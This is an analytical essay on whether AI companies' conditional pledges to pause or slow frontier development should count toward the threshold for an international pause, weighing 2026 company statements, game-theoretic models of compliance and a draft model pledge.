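# Counting AI companies' conditional pledges toward the threshold for an international AI pause

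## What a conditional AI pause is and why company pledges come into it

A conditional AI pause is an agreed halt or limit on developing the most advanced artificial intelligence that binds no one until a stated condition is met, usually that enough of the parties able to build such systems have promised to stop as well. Campaigners and academics had argued for various kinds of pause for years before companies took up the idea in 2026. In June, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so too and there were reliable means of checking. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and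 Meta*). On one Saturday in September, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

The AI industry's proposals depend on others joining in and, to an extent, on government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Anyone drafting an international pause therefore has to decide whether such conditional pledges count toward the threshold that triggers it. Treaty drafters have normally counted states toward that kind of threshold.

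### What would stop, and who could stop it

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Developers train it by running huge amounts of text and other data through it on specialised chips and repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve its outputs. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour by hand. The main physical input is compute, the processing power used in training, which is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute behind top models grew 1.5 billion-fold in fourteen years.

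Frontier training is expensive and hard to do on a small scale. It takes thousands of specialised chips, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which puts the price of sixteen Nvidia H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, a thousand chips cost about $31 million, not including the building, electricity or researchers. A frontier developer is a company or state body able to train models at or near the most capable level of the day. There are few of them, mostly in the United States and China. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and *How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, August 2026) gives a range of four to eight months.

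Each of these companies also has a host government, meaning the government with legal power over the company and its main data centres. For OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI that is the United States.

Most company leaders have talked about pacing, which means slowing capability gains without stopping them. Companies use some of their computers to train new models and others to run existing models for paying customers, which engineers call inference. The simplest rule that the AI Futures Project considers would require companies to devote all their compute to outside customers, which amounts to a pause because none is left for training. A gentler version amounts to pacing, because it reserves 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research but lets companies use the remaining 5 percent to make models more capable. Usage varies, and the AI Futures Project treats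 a pause as the strictest form of pacing, but drafters do well to keep the terms separate because a promise to slow down does not commit a company to stopping.

The term "pause" is also imprecise. Finke points out that a ceiling on training compute slows progress without ending it, since better data and algorithms keep improving models below the ceiling. *AI breakout time* (2026), a forum post, distinguishes a pause that freezes each company at its present level from one that lets trailing companies catch up to the leader but go no further. A trailing company could sign the second kind and keep training for months without violating it.

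### Stopping alone

Anthropic acknowledges that any leading developer could stop tomorrow, but says that a pause by one lab would change who the front-runner is without producing the wider deliberation it wants. Even a whole country would gain little time by pausing alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The AI Futures Project estimates about a year, reasoning that much Chinese progress comes from copying American models and using American algorithms, and would slow if the United States paused. Both figures are rough guesses. A single American company would gain less time than either, because its American rivals would also keep going.

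A company that stops alone risks losing customers, investors and its say over how the technology develops. Economists call this a collective action problem. Every company may prefer that all hold back, yet each has reason not to go first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the prisoner's dilemma, the most famous version of this problem, in which each player does better by racing, whatever the other does.

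Restraint by a single developer has some value. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, describes two forms of it. A leader can "burn" its lead by spending the months it is ahead on safety work, or a developer can drop out of the race and publish safety research for everyone to use. But the first option lasts only as long as the lead, and the second leaves the developers still racing as dangerous as before.

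Carlsmith also doubts that the prisoner's dilemma is the right model, which matters for conditional pledges. In his example of two rival countries, the chance of human extinction is 50 percent if you alone rush to build superintelligence, 60 percent if your rival gets there first, and 10 percent if neither rushes. The following values are illustrative and not his: extinction is worth 0 to you, a world you lead 1, a world your rival leads 0.5, and a shared one 0.75. If your rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 to you and holding back is worth 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.68, so you hold back. If your rival rushes, holding back is worth 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, and rushing gives you some chance of the better result, so you rush. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Each side wants to do what the other does, so the only difficulty is getting both to hold back together.

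The result depends heavily on what the players believe. Someone who puts the extinction risk from rushing at 5 percent gets 0.95 by rushing, which beats a shared world worth 0.75 even if that world is perfectly safe. Carlsmith grants that a player who does not take the risk seriously may race regardless of what others do. So a company's conditional promise can be anywhere from nearly worthless to close to self-enforcing, depending on how seriously its leaders take the risk.

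### Promises that wait for each other

An assurance contract is the standard tool for a group whose members would act together but not alone. Each party commits to do something if enough others also commit, and no one is bound until then. Signing early carries little risk because a signer never has to stop while everyone else continues.

A conditional pause takes effect when its activation condition is met. The threshold is the number in that condition, for example 75 percent of the world's frontier computing power. Checking whether the condition is met requires calculating coverage, the share of frontier capacity that would stop if everyone counted kept their word.

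In an invented case, five developers hold 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent of frontier capacity, and the threshold is 75 percent. When the two largest sign, coverage is 55 percent and both keep training. When the third signs, coverage reaches the threshold and all three must stop, while the other two continue with a quarter of the world's capacity. If the threshold were 95 percent, even the smallest developer could block the pause by refusing to sign. If it were 50 percent, the two largest would stop while 45 percent of capacity kept running. Much of the argument over thresholds is about whether it is worse to let one developer block a pause or to leave more capacity running during one.

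Something similar already exists for individuals. *Could frontier AI researchers collectively slow the race* sets out a conditional pledge under which AI researchers would walk out only once a stated condition holds, with a survey beforehand to find out under what circumstances they would act. The project has already faced the question of whether Western researchers would still take part if the scheme left out the Chinese labs.

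Here, a company pledge is a developer's promise to pause or slow if named competitors do. It differs from the conditional promises AI companies were making a few years earlier. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-then commitments for AI risk reduction* (2024) describes commitments under which a developer must have certain protections in place if its model shows a certain dangerous ability, and must delay if they are not ready. A company pledge depends instead on what competitors do, so checking whether it has fallen due requires looking at the other developers.

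### Why treaty drafters count states

A state commitment is a government's promise to make every developer under its jurisdiction pause. Existing proposals rely almost entirely on such commitments. Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than sixteen H100s' worth of computing power outside monitored facilities. Finke assumes a treaty signed by China and the members of NATO. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a global "pause button" built from limits in the chips themselves, tracking of chip sales, and export controls and licences. *New AI safety treaty paper out* proposes a network of state AI safety institutes with authority to pause development, and the campaign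 group PauseAI (2024) relies on a summit of national leaders. In these plans, companies are the parties to be regulated. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 scheme, would instead have developers coordinate their pauses among themselves, based on tests for dangerous capabilities.

There is good reason to prefer states as signatories, because a law also binds developers that never promised anything, including ones founded after the treaty. But governments are not perfectly reliable signatories either. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that complying governments could not enforce a pause on a sufficiently large and powerful holdout. Finke assumes that no state can switch off another's data centres, and expects the great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations.

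The number of states that sign is also a poor measure of how much AI training a pause would stop. A hundred governments could sign without ending a single training run if none of their countries had a frontier developer. The obvious fix is to weight each signatory by the training capacity it can halt, and a handful of companies hold most of that capacity.

There is a case for counting the companies directly, because they own or rent the machines, employ the people, and can stop a training run with an internal decision. They may also be ready to pause before their governments are. In September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety, the Los Angeles Times reported. President Trump had by then rejected calls for a slowdown, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow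 Down AI Research*. An activation condition that ignored companies would miss developers who were willing to stop when their government was not. Company pledges might also encourage governments to join, though this argument is the most speculative. A government gives up less by signing when its own industry has already agreed. The Carnegie Endowment makes a similar argument for if-then commitments, that voluntary adoption tests a rule and builds agreement around it before regulators take it up. The nearest American example so far is the White House accord of September 2026, which consists of voluntary commitments to safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

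However, companies can change their minds. Finke's treaty would require a departing state to give four months' notice, but a chief executive can abandon a public statement without notice, and a new chief executive may not feel bound by it. The temptation to defect would be strongest just after the pause began, when, as the legal publication Lawfare points out, a defector could gain market power. Anthropic also warns that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. A company's promise doesn't bind its rivals either, so every developer outside the deal remains free to race. The AI Futures Project calls voluntary agreements between companies on acceptable risk very fragile because a single frontier company could defect and set everyone racing again. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about domestic regulation for much the same reason, since states exist partly to solve coordination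 problems that private parties leave unsolved.

These objections seem to me-too pledges what a credit check is to a loan: grounds for caution about the amount.

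## What company leaders have said and which statements amount to pledges

Most of what AI leaders said in 2026 was weaker than a promise. They agreed with one another, predicted their own behaviour, or asked governments to do something. Berkowitz described 12 September 2026 as the day when "industry moguls vowed to limit themselves", but that vow is hard to find.

Anthropic supplied part of a test in its June essay. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes its view that a credible pause "has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Those are requirements for a whole agreement. To judge one company's statement, a drafter needs seven questions:

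1. Who is speaking, and can that person bind the company? A board can, and so normally can a chief executive acting for it. An employee who signs an open letter can't.
2. What act does the speaker promise? It should be something an outsider could see the company do or fail to do.
3. On whose conduct does the promise depend? "If others stop" is too loose, because a company can always find some developer that hasn't.
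4. How will anyone verify that conduct?
5. What starts the pause? There has to be a date after which the company is either pausing or in breach.
6. What ends it?
7. How can the company withdraw? If the pledge has no exit clause, the company can claim that it was free to leave whenever it liked.

A statement that fails the test for the speaker or the act is not a pledge. If it fails only on another point, such as the ending, it is an incomplete pledge, and the drafter can ask the company to supply what is missing.

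### January to July: two interviews, an essay and a letter

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would favour a pause if every other company and country joined. Hassabis said he thought so. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, blamed the difficulty of slowing down on geopolitical rivals. He said he was confident that he and Hassabis could work it out if they were competing only with each other.

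In June, Anthropic wrote that if systems existed to check on competitors, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is the Anthropic sentence that people quote most often in this debate.

The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), followed in July with its request to the US government. Its first 1,386 signatories included Amodei; Ilya Sutskever, who runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence; and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

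| | Hassabis, Davos, January | Amodei, Davos, January | Anthropic, June | *Pacing the Frontier*, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Thought he would favour a pause that everyone joined (paraphrase) | Confident that he and Hassabis could work it out (paraphrase) | "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" | "We request that the U.S. government support an international effort" |
| Speaker | Doubtful: Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet | Pass | Pass | Fail for nearly all signatories |
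| Act | Fail: an opinion | Fail: no act named | Fail: a prediction, and of either slowing or pausing | Fail: a request to someone else |
| Whose conduct | Every company and country | Google DeepMind, with foreign rivals out of the picture | Partial: developers "at or near the frontier", unnamed | Fail |
| Verification | Fail | Fail | Partial: required, but no method | Fail: the tools do not exist yet |
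| Start | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| End | Fail | Fail | Fail: "temporarily", with no date | Fail |
| Withdrawal | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Hassabis was answering a question about a pause that every company and country had joined. Even a better-worded promise with that condition would add nothing to a pause with a 75 percent threshold, because the pause would start before the promise took effect.

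The letter does not amount to a pledge either, but for a different reason. It makes a request, so a chief executive who signs it or a company that endorses it promises nothing about the company's own training runs. Some signatories wanted more, such as John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, who wrote in a personal comment that he would like labs to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

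### Predicting and promising

Anthropic's June sentence uses the verb "expect", which makes it a prediction. Someone who makes a prediction may revise it when the evidence changes, while a promise gives somebody else a claim on the person who made it. Suppose a neighbour says she expects to be home on Saturday, so you have a parcel sent to her house, but she goes out. She guessed wrong. If she had promised to be home, she would have let you down, and you could fairly ask her to fetch the parcel from the depot.

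Anthropic could therefore decline to pause, even after every rival had verifiably stopped, and still keep its word by saying that circumstances had turned out differently. This matters in an assurance contract because five companies could each expect to stop if the other four did, yet all go on training without any of them being in breach.

The sentence still has some value as evidence, since Anthropic knows more about its own intentions than outsiders do. Felstead reads it as a market leader publicly stating that it is prepared to halt its most lucrative products if competitors verifiably halt theirs, which seems a fair account of the company's attitude. Anthropic may also have been honest in writing "expect", since nobody had built the verification systems it was discussing. But the sentence expresses a willingness to halt without committing Anthropic to do so.

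AI companies can write explicit pledges, as OpenAI did in its 2018 Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, the Charter says, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project." It suggests a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

The Charter clause is worded as a commitment, but it commits OpenAI to help a rival rather than to pause. If OpenAI stopped competing and lent its staff and computers to a rival, the rival would keep training, probably faster. There would be fewer competitors, but no capacity would be taken out of use. The clause also doesn't specify who decides whether a project is value-aligned, so OpenAI could easily avoid ever triggering it.

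### September: everyone agrees to pace

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", but added that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Anthropic committed itself to only one of his plan's three steps, which was to admit embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with employee-like access. The other two steps, coordination among companies in democratic countries and coordination with authoritarian governments, were proposals to others. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes a later passage in which Amodei said that companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" while legislation is pending, which is advice that Anthropic could follow without slowing anything.

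Amodei also argued that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because beyond that point Chinese projects that hadn't slowed down would pull ahead. On the AI Futures Project's estimate of the lead, that allows four to eight months in total. The limit is in effect an unwritten exit clause, because a company following this reasoning would speed up again when Chinese developers came close. It would no longer apply in a pause that Chinese developers had joined, which is a good reason to make their participation a condition of the pledge.

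The replies came within hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI develops the Grok models, wrote, "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Hassabis, whom Berkowitz describes as chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent Alphabet, thought the essay pointed in the right direction but that "the details need working through". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* concluded that neither Altman nor Musk had fully endorsed the plan, and Musk's reply fell well short of doing so.

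Altman did promise that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. But the Los Angeles Times reported his view that pacing does not mean stopping. He wrote that progress would remain rapid, but "slower than it otherwise could be". No inspector could check this without knowing how fast OpenAI would have moved if unrestrained, and only the company is in a position to guess that.

OpenAI had raised the idea three years earlier. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers might collectively agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year, with a new organisation to back the agreement. That proposal was more specific than Altman's reply in September, since a numerical rate could be measured.

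David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves voluntarily without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know they were seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. His dare is useful even to people who don't share his suspicion, because he asked the companies to act when they had offered only approval.

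Leaders of other developers disagreed outright with the September statements. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagreed with the call for an industry-wide slowdown, although Meta AI's chief scientist had signed the employees' letter in July. Because leaders within a company can disagree in this way, the test starts with who made the statement. Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a handful of powerful labs in one country would set the limits for everybody.

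For now, a drafter has to count Chinese developers as having pledged nothing. Berkowitz wrote in September that no one in China was having the same kind of moment. The sharpest Chinese response came from the Global Times, a state newspaper, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A newspaper cannot make or rule out a pledge on a developer's behalf, so this response does not show what DeepSeek or Alibaba would do if someone offered them a reciprocal pause.

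### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree on capability limits and measure them partly by perplexity.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and before each token it assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then over N tokens

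log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of ln 2, or about 0.69, and a perplexity of 2. It would be as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely options. Lower scores mean better predictions, so a limit on capability is a score that developers promise not to go below.

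Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the scores Pachocki published for OpenAI's own models. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 in log-perplexity, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw transformative abilities emerge in cybersecurity and mathematics, and a model at about 0.76 began answering long-standing open problems. Pachocki expects more such surprises between 0.68 and 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be. If his logarithms are natural ones, as is usual, a model in that range gives the right token about a 50% chance.

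He proposed that developers commit to not crossing "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example of such a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other programs read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

The measure is attractive for anyone drafting a pause because developers already compute it and it captures progress whether people or machines did the research. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, called it "a natural metric to track and create limits around". A colleague of hers, speaking personally, thought it much better than computing power alone, because much of AI's contribution to AI research seems to come from getting more out of the same computers.

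Both comments appear in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a post by the blogger thezvi (2026). Thezvi also notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they were released almost three years apart. I think this is the most damaging fact about the measure.

Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training, the further training that teaches a finished predictor to reason and follow instructions. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed almost all of it. A change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may distort the comparison somewhat. Pachocki concedes, in the list of weaknesses that Mint's *Explained* reproduces, that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases capability without reducing perplexity.

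Scores are also hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their score per token. In a hypothetical example, two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,040. If one company's system splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other's splits it into 1,600, their models score 0.80 and 0.65 respectively. Under a limit of 0.68, the second company would have to stop and the first could continue, even though the models are equally good.

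Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this problem, and OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for it was not hard. Gaming is harder to rule out. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on the same post, thought a developer could easily worsen a model's perplexity while barely hurting the abilities the developer cares about. Davidmanheim answered that most other plausible measures would be easier to game, but agreed that deliberately sabotaging the score would be trivial.

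As a pledge, the proposal outlines a start (a model reaches the limit) and an end (monitoring reaches the milestone), which is more than the September statements did. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that he also left open what the milestone is and who would verify it. OpenAI staff told critics that they weren't making a specific proposal, and a drafter should believe them.

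### The two texts of 30 November

Eight days later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea under their own names in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and for developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders human control, and called this a commitment that every frontier lab should be willing to make.

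They have as much authority as anyone to bind OpenAI, and they used the word "commitment". But it is unclear what they committed to, because every frontier developer claims that its way of building AI keeps people in control, so none would have to change anything to comply. The commitment also doesn't depend on what competitors do, which makes it a red line for OpenAI to interpret rather than a conditional pledge. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the text leaves out who would verify the limits and what would happen to a lab that broke them. Altman called it "a high-level idea" in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

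*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), from the same day, makes it harder to count Anthropic. In it, Amodei wrote that he continues to think stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". In June, Anthropic had expected to pause if others did, so its position may have changed.

Whether the June and November statements are compatible depends on which pause he had in mind. He gives three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and it can be built safely. The worry about authoritarian states applies to a pause by America or Anthropic alone, and it disappears if China stops too. If he meant a pause of that kind, the statements are compatible. But the other two reasons apply just as well to a pause that everyone has joined. If they are enough on their own to make a pause undesirable, Anthropic's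 June prediction no longer holds.

thezvi presumes that Amodei would oppose a full pause even if all relevant parties joined it, and wants him to say so plainly if that is his view. A drafter has a simpler question to put to him, since the June essay concerned a temporary pause: would Anthropic join one that met the conditions it set out in June? Until he answers, the June sentence is too uncertain to count, even as a prediction. It is worth noticing that OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* had been more careful in 2023, when the company denied only that stopping development "forever" was possible or desirable. That leaves room for a pause of a year. Amodei's sentence has no such qualification.

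In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, disagrees with Amodei about the order of events. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. Much of the disagreement is about how long safety work will take. Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead would allow, and so expects an international deal to be necessary.

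Amodei's November text contains one plain statement about stopping. If Anthropic ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely, he wrote, "we would stop". The speaker has authority and the act is clear, but the trigger is a belief inside the company, which outsiders cannot observe and which does not depend on what competitors do. thezvi sees no explanation of why Anthropic would notice in time if it were wrong to believe that it could build AI safely.

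### Whether a pledge to pace counts toward a pause

Most of these leaders have offered, at best, to slow down AI development. Counting such offers toward a pause would overstate how much training the pledges would stop, because a company that slows down still trains AI.

Suppose the threshold is 75 percent of capacity. Companies with 50 percent have promised to pause, and another company with 30 percent has promised to improve its models at half its former speed. If the drafter counts that second promise in full, coverage comes to 80 percent and the pause begins. The companies that promised to pause stop improving their models, and the company that promised only to slow down overtakes them without breaking its promise.

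It is a mistake to add the two kinds of promise together, even if a promise to pace gets only half credit. In this case, half credit doesn't start the pause, because coverage comes to only 65 percent. But if the pausing companies held 62 percent, half credit would bring the total to 77 percent and start a pause that stopped companies holding only 62 percent. It would be safer to give pacing its own threshold. A promise to pace would count only toward that threshold, while a promise to pause could count toward both, since a company that has stopped has also slowed down.

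Capability limits of the kind Pachocki proposed fall in between. They require a developer to stop only once it reaches the limit. A firm promise to respect such a limit could therefore count toward a pause if the developer is already at the limit and the limit also covers post-training.

### Which statements pass

None of them passes all seven questions. The table gives the results for the Charter and the autumn statements.

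| Statement | Words | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project" | Speaker; start in part | Act (the rival keeps training), whose conduct, verification, end, withdrawal |
| Amodei, 12 September | "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" | Speaker; verification in part | Act, whose conduct, start, end, withdrawal |
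| Altman, 12 September | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" | Speaker | All the rest |
| Musk, 12 September | "Dario is right" | Speaker | All the rest |
| Hassabis, 12 September | "The details need working through" | None; authority doubtful | All seven |
| Pachocki, 22 November | "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" | None in full; start, end and verification in outline | Speaker, act, whose conduct, withdrawal |
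| Amodei, 30 November | "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop" | Speaker, act | Whose conduct, verification, start, end, withdrawal |
| Altman and Brockman, 30 November | "would rather never build superintelligence" | Speaker | All the rest |

Anthropic's June sentence remains the closest thing to a company pledge, because it ties the company's own slowing or pausing to what competitors verifiably do. To count as a pledge, it would need a different verb, a choice between slowing and pausing, and four terms that it lacks.

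### A model pledge

The following draft would pass. The figures in square brackets are placeholders for negotiation.

> 1. The board of [Company] has adopted this pledge, and the chief executive signs it on the company's behalf.
> 2. During a pause, [Company] will not train any new model using more than [10²⁴] FLOP, train existing models further to make them more capable, or do research intended to make future models more capable. It may continue to serve customers with models it released before the pause, fix faults in them, and do safety research.
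> 3. This pledge takes effect when developers holding at least [75] percent of the world's frontier computing power, including every developer named in Schedule A, have signed the same pledge or have come under a law that requires the same conduct. Schedule A names developers in both the United States and China.
> 4. [Inspector] will calculate that percentage and verify that every signatory, including [Company], has stopped. [Company] will give the inspector access to its data centres, training records and staff.
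> 5. The pause starts [14] days after the inspector publishes a finding that the condition in clause 3 holds.
> 6. The pause ends after [12] months, or earlier if the inspector finds that developers have reached the safety milestone in Schedule B. Signatories may renew it by agreement.
> 7. [Company] may withdraw by giving [30] days' public notice before a pause starts or [120] days' public notice during one, and will keep this pledge until the notice expires. If the inspector finds that another signatory has broken the pause and has not stopped within [14] days, [Company] may withdraw at once.

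Clause 2 covers post-training and research as well as large training runs. Stein-Perlman objected that if a pause limited only models, companies would keep collecting better methods and could use them all on the day it ended. The clause addresses this objection, but its boundary is vague because much safety research also makes models more useful. A drafter who finds the research ban unenforceable could drop it, but should then expect a jump in capability when the pause ends.

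Clause 3 depends on signatures, while Anthropic's June wording depends on other developers having slowed or stopped. If two companies each promise to stop once the other has stopped, both can wait forever without breaking their promises. If their promises depend on signatures instead, they can stop on the same day.

Clause 6 includes a fixed term because the milestone may never arrive. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and few boards would sign a pause that could unintentionally last indefinitely. Someone who shares Lifland's view will find twelve months far too short and can write in a longer term. The 120 days' notice in clause 7 roughly matches the four months in Finke's proposed treaty, so that a company could not leave faster than a state.

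Anthropic would be the natural company to ask first, because its June sentence is the closest to the draft and its answer would clarify what Amodei meant in November.

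## Whether a company would keep its pledge with no government behind it

If developers holding 75 percent of frontier computing power had signed the model pledge and the pause had begun, any of them could still restart training by internal decision, and no court or regulator would step in. The main deterrent would be the prospect that the others would restart too.

### When keeping a pledge pays

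Game theorists analyse this situation as a repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice in every period, here a quarter of a year. A company earns R in a quarter when everyone pauses, T when it trains secretly while the others pause, and P when everyone races. The company is tempted to cheat because T is larger than R, and the pause is worth having because R is larger than P. The company gives the next quarter a weight of d compared with this one, so at d = 0.9 a dollar next quarter counts as 90 cents today.

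Suppose the others discover the cheating after k quarters, resume training and never pause again. A company that keeps its pledge earns R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R / (1 − d). A cheat earns T for k quarters and P from then on, which adds up to [T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k] / (1 − d). Keeping the pledge pays at least as well when

d^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With T = 10, R = 6 and P = 2, the right-hand side is 4/8, or 0.5. If the others notice cheating after one quarter, d must be at least 0.5. At exactly 0.5, honesty and cheating are both worth 12. If the others take four quarters to notice, d must be at least the fourth root of 0.5, about 0.84.

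An ordinary business that discounts future profits by 10 percent a year has a quarterly discount factor d of about 0.98. With these payoffs, it would keep its pledge even if cheating went unnoticed for seven years. This result is implausibly optimistic because of the assumptions behind it.

The discount factor d has to reflect the chance that the arrangement lasts as well as the company's patience. Suppose that each quarter there is a 20 percent chance that a developer outside the deal makes a breakthrough, after which it no longer matters who kept the pledge. The company's d then falls from 0.98 to about 0.78, and it would cheat if it expected its cheating to go undetected for a year. A start-up that may run out of money, or a chief executive who expects to lose the job, has a low d for similar reasons.

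The threat to resume racing also has to be believable. Companies that paused because they thought racing was dangerous would have to race themselves to punish a cheater, so they might prefer to overlook a small breach. The model pledge makes retaliation easier by letting signatories withdraw at once if a breach continues for 14 days, but they may still not want to retaliate.

Even when the condition holds, racing is still a sensible choice if everyone else races, as in Carlsmith's stag hunt. A company whose leaders think secret training could end in catastrophe may value T below R. It then has no reason to cheat, whatever the value of d, and its rivals don't need to threaten it.

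### If a short lead becomes permanent

The formula assumes that a cheater's advantage ends when the others catch it. That is reasonable for a price-fixing cartel, where a member that undercuts the rest gains sales until a price war starts. It may not be reasonable for AI that improves AI. A developer a few months ahead could use its better model to speed up research, build an even better model, and widen its lead even after its rivals resumed training.

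Let q be the chance that the cheat's lead has become permanent by the time the others notice, and suppose a company with a permanent lead keeps earning T forever. After discovery, the cheat then expects qT + (1 − q)P per quarter instead of P. With the same payoffs as before, a company keeps its pledge if d^k ≥ 0.5 / (1 − q). The table gives the lowest d that meets this condition.

| Chance that the lead is permanent | Found after one quarter | Found after two quarters | Found after four quarters |
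|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 25% | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 40% | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 50% or more | No d is enough | No d is enough | No d is enough |

Once q, the chance that cheating produces a permanent lead, reaches one half, patience no longer helps keep a company to its pledge, because a more patient company also places more value on a permanent lead. Slow detection gives a cheating company more quarters of the payoff T and more time to make its lead permanent. If each undetected quarter carries a 15 percent chance of a permanent lead, q is 48 percent after four quarters and 56 percent after five. With these payoffs, an inspector who needs five quarters to find a secret training run would not deter any company.

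Nobody knows the real value of q, but there is some evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. METR researchers spent August to October inside Anthropic and estimated that its models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Tech Trenches, a blog hostile to Anthropic, gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and says METR attributed around 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. It also says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A doubling is far from a runaway lead, but it is enough to make a rival worry about being a year late.

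*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a related problem between two countries. In the model, installed computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a country that cheats in the second year can reach the frozen frontier sooner than one that cheats on the first day, leaving the country that kept its word less time to respond. In the main example, the trailing country starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. After two years of pause, it would need only 5.7 months. Deterring it takes more monitoring as this window shrinks, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to one side.

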